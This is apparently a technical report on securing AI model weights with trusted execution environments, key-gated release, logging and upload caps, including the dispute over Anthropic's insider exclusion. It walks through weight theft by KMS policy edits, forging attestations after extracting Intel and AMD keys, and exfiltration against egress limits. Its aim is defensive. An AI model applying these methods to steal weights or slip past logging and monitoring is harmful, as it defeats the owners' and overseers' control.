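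If the owner trains the model outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before they are encrypted for delivery, and staff who handle that copy can steal it without needing a key from the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the copy after encryption or, for the riskiest models, training inside a TEE as well. If the owner keeps an unencrypted backup, insiders with access to it can still steal the weights, however strict the key release policy is.

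### One policy edit

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a model owner who uses AWS. An employee who legitimately holds that account could misuse it in the same way.

In our example, the administrator searches the owner's cloud storage and finds the terabyte of encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. They look up which KMS key wrapped it. The policy on that key allows only an attested guest to use it, so a direct request from the administrator would fail. But the administrator is allowed to edit the policy, and adds a rule that lets their own account decrypt without an attestation.

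They send the wrapped data key to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns the 32 bytes in plaintext, as it does for any ordinary decryption request. They can then delete the new rule, which may have existed for less than a minute. At the speeds given earlier, copying and decrypting the terabyte takes about a quarter of an hour.

Customers notice nothing. The administrator hasn't started a guest or forged an attestation, so every running guest passes if the owner demands a fresh attestation. The KMS's log should contain the edit and the request, but somebody has to check it, and the weights may have been stolen by then.

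Removing the administrator's permission to decrypt wouldn't have helped, because they could have given it back to themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the decryption policy can, in effect, decrypt the model. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can make someone else a policy editor. An owner who wants to know how many people can get the weights therefore has to count everyone who can decrypt, edit the policy or appoint a policy editor, which may be far more people than the KMS's policy lists.

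Outsiders can also gain an insider's powers by tricking or recruiting an employee, hacking an employee's workstation, or finding a leaked access token. RAND (2024) asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed with various methods against a single target. For bribing staff or otherwise winning their cooperation, the averaged score corresponds to a 60–80% chance of success for attackers such as major criminal groups and industrial spies, and over 80% for the most capable states. These are rough judgments rather than measured success rates, but they suggest an owner shouldn't assume everyone with access will stay loyal.

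### Where should the KMS run?

The AWS example depends partly on where the KMS is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations, and the owner has to trust different people depending on which is used.

| Location | Whom the owner has to trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own KMS, in the owner's account | The owner's cloud administrators and the cloud company | One compromised account may be enough |
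| A KMS on the owner's own machine | The owner's KMS administrators | Building it securely and checking attestations correctly |
| A KMS inside the TEE | Whoever builds and approves the image, and the hardware manufacturer | Keeping the key when the guest stops |

The cloud company's KMS is the most convenient option because it may already be able to check attestations from that company's protected machines. But the company has physical and network access to the KMS, so it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who adopted key gating because they didn't trust the company would lose much of the benefit by using its KMS.

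Running the KMS on the owner's own machine, possibly with a different cloud company, keeps the keys away from the company that hosts the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". That seems too strong, because whoever administers the machine for the owner could be dishonest or careless. However, taking over the owner's main cloud account is no longer enough to edit the policy. The owner also has to protect the keys and the network connection, and write the code that verifies attestations. The flaws that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's attestation checks show how easily even a large company can get that code wrong.

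If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the key is generated in that hardware-isolated environment and never leaves it. Administrators cannot get the key by editing a policy, provided the image has no function for exporting keys. But a guest loses its memory when it stops, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some protected machines have no persistent storage for secrets. The KMS could keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down, but this complicates the engineering.

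If a guest holding the only key crashes, the encrypted weights can no longer be decrypted. The owner would probably keep another copy of the weights for recovery, and must then decide who can access it. Putting the key in a TEE protects the weights from insiders only if the recovery procedure is equally strict.

### Dividing the powers

NVIDIA's table of roles is meant to prevent any one party from completing the theft alone. The operator of the servers shouldn't get the keys, and the key-release authority shouldn't control the servers. The company that supplies the confidential-computing software writes the attestation client and the measuring tools. It shouldn't hold production keys unless the parties have explicitly chosen it to run the key-release service.

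The AWS administrator succeeded because one account controlled the encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and the policy. Under NVIDIA's division of roles, a dishonest KMS administrator could unwrap the data key but would need somebody else to supply the terabyte of encrypted weights, while a dishonest platform operator would have the encrypted weights but couldn't unwrap the key. An owner can get some of this benefit just by putting the storage and the KMS in separate accounts with different administrators.

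The two could still work together, and the KMS administrator might find the encrypted file in a poorly protected backup. NVIDIA's table also gives the key-release authority control of the reference values, the verifier's policy, the release policy and the KMS configuration. If one employee of that authority controls all four, they can approve their own image and release the key to it. The owner therefore needs to divide these powers among people as well as organisations.

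### Two people for every change

Two-party authorisation means that a change takes effect only after a second person approves it. RAND asks for this from the third of its five security levels up, the first level meant to stop insiders. At least two people have to approve each update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by using a function that forces a change through or by editing the files directly.

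If policy changes had needed two people's approval, the KMS in the AWS example would have kept the old policy until a colleague approved the new rule. To stop all the insiders in the first table who work through the key release process, the approval requirement has to cover the policy, the reference values, the images, the KMS software and the list of people allowed to approve changes. Requiring two approvals for policy changes adds little protection if one cloud administrator can appoint both approvers.

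Some invented numbers show how much the second approval can help. Suppose 20 people can change the policy, and each has a 1% chance per year of becoming dishonest or losing control of their account. If one person can make a change alone, the chance that someone can misuse the policy in a given year is about 18%. If two people are needed, it falls to about 1.7%. With five people instead of 20, the chances are about 5% and 0.1%.

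The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but they often aren't. One hacker might take over two employees' laptops through the same management software and approve their own change overnight. For its fourth level, RAND therefore recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving a proposed change to the code that handles weights, so that more people can see it. That wait is a problem when a flaw becomes public and a patched image needs quick approval. An owner could let staff remove reference values immediately but make them wait to add new ones, since removing a value can interrupt the service but can't release a key.

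A second approver also has to understand the change. A colleague who sees only a new 64-character measurement can't tell what the image contains without independently building it from the reviewed source.

RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access. At its third level, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 could copy them. Some of the experts it consulted thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

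Anthropic announced similar controls in October 2024, according to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to require approval by several people, to end permanent high-privilege access to weights, and to grant temporary access only with a justification, a hardware login device and an employee's approval. It called the plans non-binding but said many of the security measures it listed were already in place.

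### No way to log in

Operations staff normally log in to a server to investigate a fault. In a protected guest, that login would let them read the weights back from the GPUs, as the hacker in the vLLM example could, and the launch measurement would still match. Leaving remote login out of the image removes this route, and because the measurement covers the image, the owner can confirm that remote login is absent.

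Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the cloud company can avoid installing its own control programs inside customers' virtual machines. But its staff may still have administrative interfaces outside those machines, which they can use to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services, including their security policies. A cloud company can also restrict these interfaces. AWS designed its Nitro system to prevent operator access entirely, and an outside company reviewed that claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that without such a review, outsiders have difficulty checking whether the restrictions work.

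Going without remote login also makes faults harder to fix. Staff may ask for more detailed logs, memory dumps or an emergency image that allows login, and any of these could expose the weights. If someone approves the emergency image for one incident and forgets to remove its measurement, anyone who can start a guest and log in to it can use the image later.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

An AI developer has to decide which insiders it promises to stop. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the policy's ASL-3 standard is meant to make models harder to misuse and their weights harder to steal. Anthropic first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

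On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and state-compromised insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Before that, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log. The new version defined a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to the systems that handle model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised to defend against "basic" insiders, who have no such access.

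Most of the insiders in this section's first table would probably count as sophisticated under that definition. Despite the shared number, ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's third level, which is meant to stop insiders generally.

### Do a cloud company's staff count?

In November 2025, the change led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who had written a post accusing Anthropic of breaking its policy, argued with two Anthropic employees, Holden Karnofsky and Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer.

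Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably not keeping its policy's promise to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in their data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could read the weights from a running machine.

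Clinton replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern.

The dispute then shifted to the meaning of "insider". Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean people who work at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would be sophisticated insiders. He estimated that including cloud staff would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky thought the word naturally covers anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a US government definition. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. He also argued that the main danger from models at this level came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so stopping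 opportunistic thieves mattered most.

Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which a data-centre manager has without being authorised to see the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights and didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. On his reading, the exclusion doesn't cover the manager, so the promise should still apply to them. He guessed that the manager would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but he wasn't confident.

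Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because a reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on the list of attackers would expect it to include the companies with the easiest access. Karnofsky's position on the size of the risk is reasonable, and Habryka partly agreed with it. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year. Discovery would cause a major scandal, and another participant thought it would probably lead to criminal charges.

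The participants were partly arguing about different attacks. One defended cloud security by citing AWS's Nitro system, which gives AWS staff no means of reading customers' data. Habryka answered that someone with unlimited access to the hardware has other methods. They can both be right, since a TEE can block an administrator's software without being designed to stop physical attacks, as is the case with NVIDIA's. Clinton couldn't discuss the partnerships, so it remained unclear what protects Claude on any particular server.

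Another participant raised a problem that applies whoever employs the insider. Criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The participant asked how Anthropic can be highly protected against organised criminals, whom the policy promises to stop, if the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff. An owner who leaves dishonest insiders out of its threat model still needs controls against criminals who use an honest insider's account.

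### The current policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but that plan alone doesn't bring sophisticated insiders back within their scope.

Under the stricter industry recommendations, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields, including AI itself, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", mainly to stop insiders from getting around the rules on how they may use the model. For theft of weights, the policy's suggested security is roughly equal to RAND's fourth level.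 Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's plan for that stage relies more on detection. The company intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. The plan counts AI systems among those insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that organisations should treat an AI agent with access to sensitive systems as an insider risk.

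The policy also says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, a developer that rents servers from a rival could presumably leave that rival out of its threat model. Habryka's scenario would then depend on how well the regime was enforced.

### What RAND's highest levels require

RAND's fourth level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and its fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At the fourth level, RAND sets three conditions for using a TEE to protect weights:

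- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key is stored nowhere else.
- It runs only audited, signed code chosen in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's response.

Ordinary key gating fails the second condition. In our example, the owner generates the data key on its own machine and has an outside KMS wrap it, so an employee could copy the key before the first guest starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's condition effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. RAND wrote in 2024 that protected GPUs didn't meet the first condition, and NVIDIA still says its design doesn't cover physical attacks.

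An owner can come closest to meeting the third condition with careful audits and reproducible builds. But anyone who can sign new code without review can replace the audited program, so the condition also depends on two-party authorisation.

At the fifth level, RAND proposed a specialised device for running models in production, modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that companies use to protect important keys. The weights would stay inside the device, which could run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for exporting it. The hardware would enforce this limit, so neither a policy editor nor someone who signs images could remove it. RAND thought this would give much stronger protection than its other proposals, but it knew of no existing device of this kind, and many design questions remained open.

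RAND also wants no recovery route for the keys at this level. No administrator would then have the power to restore access after an accident, a power that a dishonest insider could misuse and an outsider could target. But if the owner loses a key, nobody can ever decrypt the data it protected.

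## What does gating add, and how far can it be relied on?

Key gating limits decryption to machines that can prove they run an approved guest, and it gives the owner a record of each release. In 2025, researchers showed that a thief can forge the proof with equipment costing under $1,000. An owner can recover much of the protection by accepting only machines listed in advance. The record stops at release, so it can't show whether anyone copied the weights afterwards.

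### An ordinary key and a gated one

Suppose the owner of our one-terabyte model doesn't use gating and gives the operator the encrypted file and the 32-byte data key. Anyone who copies both can decrypt the weights on their own computer without the owner's software, and the owner has no way to notice.

A KMS that requires only an access token is somewhat better, because it logs each request and the owner can cancel a stolen token. But it still gives the data key to anyone who presents a valid token, whatever machine they use.

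A gated KMS also requires an attestation. A thief with the file, the wrapped data key and a valid token has to start the approved image on genuine protected hardware, then break into the guest while it is running. Breaking in takes a working attack on current software, and the key request may alert the owner.

| What the attacker has | Data key given to the operator | KMS with an access token | Gated KMS |
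|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file only | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it |
| Encrypted file, wrapped data key and access token | Doesn't apply | Can decrypt anywhere, but the KMS logs the request | Has to break into an approved guest or forge an attestation |
| Control of the server | Can read the weights | Can read the weights | Has to break into the guest or defeat the TEE |
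| Encrypted file and the data key itself | Can decrypt anywhere | Can decrypt anywhere | Can decrypt anywhere |

Gating therefore helps most against someone who steals stored files, such as a backup. It helps less against the operator, who already has a running guest to attack.

The thief may also be able to choose the machine. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, explains in *Mind the Gap* that an attestation identifies the processor model, its firmware and the guest's launch state, but not the server's location. A server in a garage can produce the same attestation as one in a guarded data centre. If the KMS accepts any genuine processor, a thief can run the approved image on a server at home and attack the hardware at leisure.

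### How TEE.fail extracts an attestation key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* how to do this to current Intel servers. They built an interposer that fits between a memory module and its slot, and connected it to an old logic analyser, which records electrical signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

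The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext on Intel's servers, as it does on the AMD systems in *HyperTheft*. Intel's earlier protection for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the method so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker also has to control the host's operating system. Someone who owns the server can do this. Intel requires at least eight memory modules and the interposer can watch only one channel, so Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the processor's caches to force it to fetch the data from memory, and controlled the protected program's progress to record at the right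 moments.

The attack targeted a small Intel-signed program that certifies the machine's attestation keys. For each signature, the program generates a secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, looking up the entry for each group of bits. If it takes four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 lookups.

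The interposer records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table. The attacker knows the order of the entries, so these recordings form a dictionary. Each later lookup produces a ciphertext from the dictionary, which reveals four more bits of *k*, so the attacker knows the whole number after 64 lookups.

That is enough to calculate the signing key. In this type of signature, the two published values *r* and *s* satisfy

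*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is the hash of the signed message and *d* is the signing key. (The arithmetic is modulo a large public number.) The attacker now knows everything except *d*, and rearranging gives

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature. Their machines had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's attestation system rated them "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. Schneier on Security's page describes a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives a time of about 15 minutes.

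### Passing NVIDIA's attestation without protection

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign any statement. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, they forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level.

They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

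Having the main processor's signature cover the GPU report as well, as described earlier, prevents this only while that signature is trustworthy. Someone who can forge it can attach a report from any GPU they have access to, including a rented one.

To steal our terabyte model, the thief would start with the encrypted file, the wrapped data key and permission to contact the KMS. The KMS sends a nonce. On an ordinary computer, the thief generates a public-private key pair and writes a statement containing the nonce, the public key and the measurements of the approved image. They add a fresh report from a rented GPU and sign the statement with the stolen key. The statement passes the KMS's checks, so the KMS encrypts the data key to the thief's public key. The approved guest never runs, so the thief doesn't need to find a bug in it.

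No one appears to have published a theft of a large model's weights by this method. The closest demonstration is the related WireTap attack. The Ritual engineer reports that researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential. The network then sent them its consensus seed, a secret meant only for protected machines. Releasing a data key to a forged guest would be the same kind of failure.

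### Why one stolen key affects every owner

Suppose an owner runs 50 servers in a well-guarded building, but its KMS accepts any up-to-date Intel processor. A thief could buy a server with such a processor, extract its attestation key at home and forge an attestation for the owner's image without going near the building. The same key would work against any other owner with the same policy, so the security of all these owners depends on the least protected server anywhere that has an accepted processor.

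The thief still needs the encrypted weights and access to the KMS. An operator normally has both, but an outsider has to steal them. Owners should therefore keep protecting the KMS with passwords, access tokens and network restrictions even when it checks attestations.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. Chuang and colleagues set up an automated service that produced forged attestations on request. Intel then added the service's key to its revocation lists and asked anyone who verifies attestations to use a list refreshed after 9 November. The researchers' sample verification tool came with an older copy of the list, so it continued to accept the forgeries, as would a KMS with a stale list.

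### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers had published two similar attacks shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 that TEE.fail targets.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted traffic |
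| Protection it attacks | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Extracts an attestation key | Gains access to protected memory | Extracts an attestation key on Intel; reads a guest's signing keys on AMD |

WireTap builds the same kind of dictionary as TEE.fail. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, WireTap recovers the key that Intel's attestation program signs with, which lets the attacker forge statements that look genuine. The Ritual engineer says this took under 45 minutes.

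Battering RAM actively interferes with memory, using a device that behaves normally while the server starts, so start-up checks find nothing wrong. The attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects requests for protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an older copy. Software fixes had dealt with BadRAM, an earlier version of the idea. But KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

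The results for AMD are less severe than those for Intel in one respect, because Chuang and colleagues don't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. They did recover signing keys from a cryptography program inside a guest on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

### Forging AMD attestations through software

Shen and Qin (2026) did extract AMD's key material, without opening the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which an operator can do remotely.

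AMD designed these processors so that breaking old firmware wouldn't help anyone forge attestations for newer firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and for each firmware layer the chip hashes its way down from version 255:

seed for version *v* − 1 = Hash(seed for version *v*)

Firmware at version 10 receives the seed for version 10 and can calculate the seed for version 9, but not the one for version 11, because nobody can run the hash backwards. Anyone who gets the root seed can calculate them all.

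In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in the start-up code built permanently into the chip. Shen and Qin used this flaw, together with an old firmware version, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The chip stores the root seed in 256 fuses, each of which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The hardware stopped the researchers' code from reading the fuses, but not from writing to them.

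One of their methods exploits this by setting a single fuse to 1, restarting the server and checking whether the chip's attestation key has changed. If it has, the fuse was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 fuses reveals the original seed. It also ruins the seed in the chip, but the attacker can use the original to sign forgeries on another computer.

AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That reply doesn't address the purpose of the design, which was to protect newer firmware versions even after someone broke an old one. Since the attacker can forge an attestation report for any firmware version, requiring the latest version doesn't help. An owner can protect itself by not accepting Milan processors.

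In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software attack on AMD's servers. A malicious host could use it to read and alter a guest's memory and forge attestations, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* in Tom's Hardware. Shen and Qin write that AMD has issued updates for flaws of this kind, so it is useful here for the KMS to require a minimum version.

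The program that checks attestations can be faulty too. In August, Intel (2026) announced a high-severity flaw in its verification library and released updates. An owner whose KMS uses the library has to patch it as promptly as they patch the guests.

### What the chipmakers say

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, states that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that an update can't change the memory encryption in current processors, so those servers will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

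AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise promises no fix, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer about the technique behind Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, in December 2025 AMD released firmware to counter another physical attack on SEV-SNP as an extra precaution, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

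The companies are consistent, since they never promised to stop someone who opens the server. Their position is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, where strangers can't get at the memory modules. The lack of physical protection is a bigger problem for an owner who delivers encrypted weights to customers' premises, because the customer has physical access to the server and is also the party that key gating is supposed to keep out.

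### Do newer processors fix it?

AMD's newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series, may resist some of these attacks. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the series' security features, and StorageReview reports that the processors can attest to their manufacturing history. But the phrase doesn't specify which physical attacks AMD means, and a processor's manufacturing history can't show whether somebody later put an interposer under its memory.

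Intel plans to release a new server processor, Diamond Rapids, in 2027. ServeTheHome reports that it has a memory encryption engine, but the processors that TEE.fail broke also have one.

A processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time it writes it to stop the dictionary attack. It would also have to detect when someone replaces memory with an older copy. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for very large memories needs more research. An owner shouldn't count on a fix until a manufacturer includes interposers in its threat model and outside researchers have tested the result.

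### Accepting only listed machines

Until then, an owner can make the KMS check which processor signed the attestation as well as what that processor is running. The owner records the identities of its 50 servers when it installs them, and the KMS refuses all others.

Checking the processor's identity against the list of 50 servers stops a thief who uses a key stolen from any other server. The thief can put any measurement in a forged attestation but can't alter the processor's identity, which is in a certificate signed by Intel. The forged attestation therefore identifies an unlisted server and fails the check. To pass, the thief needs a key from one of the listed servers, which means getting an interposer into a guarded building.

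Before the attacks, many blockchain companies let anyone with a valid attestation join their networks. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them afterwards. WireTap had recommended such controls.

Compiling the list is harder when somebody else owns the servers. The owner needs the cloud company to confirm that a processor is in its data centre, and the Ritual engineer found that the large providers differed:

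- Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro system included a signature from the provider.
- Google's confidential virtual machines had no such signature for Intel's or AMD's technology, although Google was reportedly working on one.
- Smaller providers such as OVH, which rent out whole servers, had none either.

Intel is developing a standard form of this confirmation, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The cloud company would sign one for each server, and the KMS would match its identity number to the one in the attestation. The standard is still a draft. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for producing the statements, but so far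 the tool only extracts the identity numbers.

The statements could also go out of date. Intel's software gives them a default lifetime of five years, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Flashbots warns that a stolen server that isn't reset keeps its identity and can keep passing the check until the statement expires or the provider revokes it. A dishonest provider could also secretly move a listed server out of the building, so the list is only as reliable as the provider's inventory.

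*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a more demanding check that Flashbots developed for the same purpose. It combines Intel's attestation with one from a TPM, a security chip that records what software the host started. The guest's attestation includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key, and the verifier checks that the two sets of measurements agree. This gives the owner evidence about the host's software as well as the server's location. But the check works only if the provider gives customers access to the TPM, and many providers don't.

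None of these checks can make a building secure. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, which would stop most outsiders but not necessarily an employee with a few minutes alone at a server. When the servers are on a customer's premises, the list can prevent forgeries by others but not by that customer.

### What the release log contains

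Any KMS can log which account requested a key. Gating adds the measurement to the log, so the owner can also see what software received the key.

According to AWS's documentation, its KMS records decryption requests in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. Each entry contains the time, the account that made the request, the network address it came from and the KMS key involved. If the request carried an attestation from one of AWS's protected machines, the entry also identifies that machine and includes the image's hash and other measurements. If the KMS refused the request, the entry contains an error code.

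A KMS that checks Intel, AMD and NVIDIA attestations should record the same information, along with the identities of the processor and GPUs. Without the processor's identity, the owner can't tell which machine's key signed a forged attestation.

Suppose our example guest starts twice from the same approved image. On 5 October, it gets the key at 9:00 and serves customers for four weeks. On 2 November, it gets the key at 9:00 again, but an hour later an attacker exploits a bug in the inference engine and copies the weights.

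| Log field | 5 October | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| Requester | Operator's service account | Operator's service account |
| Image hash | a41f… | a41f… |
| KMS key | Key for this model | Key for this model |
| Decision | Released | Released |

The entries match apart from the date, because the KMS wrote both before anything went wrong. A clean log therefore isn't evidence that the weights are safe. If the weights turn up on the internet, though, the owner can use the log to see which guests received the key and start the investigation with those.

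### What the log can reveal

The log is most useful when the owner knows what it should contain. If 50 servers each restart once a month, the owner should see about 50 releases a month. Any extra release needs an explanation, as does a server that requests the key every hour, since an operator might be restarting it to collect side-channel data.

The log could even expose a forged attestation from a listed server. Say a thief has extracted server 17's key and uses it to request the data key. The log then shows a release to server 17. If the owner's monitoring shows that server 17 has been running without interruption for two weeks, the release is suspicious, because a running guest has no reason to request the key again.

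The KMS should record the measurement and processor identity for refused requests as well as releases, because the owner needs those details to distinguish a mistake from an attack. If a guest requests the key with the measurement of a retired image, someone may have forgotten to update a server, or an attacker may be trying to run a version with a known flaw. Repeated requests from unlisted processors are more suspicious.

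AWS logs policy changes as separate entries. An administrator who briefly gives their own account permission to decrypt, as in the earlier example, leaves at least three entries: the policy edit, the decryption and the edit that reverses the first. The decryption entry also lacks the attestation fields. An automatic alert for any decryption without those fields would detect this, though probably too late to stop it.

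### Who can tamper with the log?

The server's operator and an attacker inside the guest normally can't change the log, because the KMS writes it on a different machine. The people who run the KMS are a greater risk. On a KMS the owner built, an administrator may be able to delete entries or switch off logging before releasing a key.

AWS keeps a 90-day history of KMS events that customers, including their administrators, can't edit. To keep a longer record, an owner must have CloudTrail copy the events to storage, but an administrator can stop the copying, exclude KMS events from it or delete the stored files. CloudTrail can also produce a signed summary of the files every hour, which makes later changes detectable. The owner still has to trust AWS to record the events honestly.

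An owner can reduce the risk by sending the log to an account with different administrators, where the KMS staff can add entries but not remove them. Someone outside the KMS team should also compare the log with the schedule of planned restarts.

### Keeping the KMS offline

An online KMS will answer a forged request at any time. If the owner disconnects the KMS between uses, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models, it can't answer requests sent while it is offline. A server that runs for four weeks needs the key only once, so if staff connect the KMS for an hour to start the server, an attacker can reach the KMS for 0.15% of those four weeks.

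Scheduling the key release also gives staff a chance to notice a forged attestation. If they expect one request and set the KMS to release the key once, an attacker has to send a request before the real guest does. The real guest's request then fails, and staff know that something else has received the key. With an online KMS, the extra release might go unnoticed among many others.

This is practical for a few servers that rarely restart. With 50 servers, each restarting once every four weeks at a different time, the KMS would be online for 50 hours, or about 7% of the time. Staff could shorten that by restarting the servers together, but a server that crashes at night stays down until enough authorised people are available to connect the KMS.

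A disconnected KMS also misses updates, so before each release, staff have to install any security fixes for the verification software and load the latest revocation lists. Otherwise, the KMS could accept a key that Intel revoked while it was offline.

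## Can decrypted weights be kept from leaving?

An attacker who has taken over the guest can read the weights but still has to send them somewhere. Because the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate answers, a cap on egress (data leaving the protected environment) can let the answers through while slowing a theft enough for staff to notice and stop it. How well this works depends on how much text the service sends and whether the attacker also controls whatever enforces the cap.

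In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that a low enough upload limit could protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the servers running the model, and that such limits are relatively simple to enforce.

### How long does a terabyte take?

Copying our example model out at 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds, too little time for anyone to react. It would take about three months at 1 megabit per second, the rate in the side-channel example.

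| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte from one server | After 16-fold compression | From 50 servers, each with this cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 14 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days | 1.9 days |

The 16-fold figure comes from Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, which found that an attacker who compresses weights for theft, rather than for running the model, could shrink them by up to that much with minimal trade-offs. This could cut the time a theft takes from months to days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies the same threat. Our model already uses one byte per parameter, so it may shrink less than one that uses two.

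The attacker can also use several servers at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the model. Even if each were capped at 1 Mbit/s, together they could send a terabyte in 13 minutes. The cap therefore has to cover the combined traffic of every server that holds the weights.

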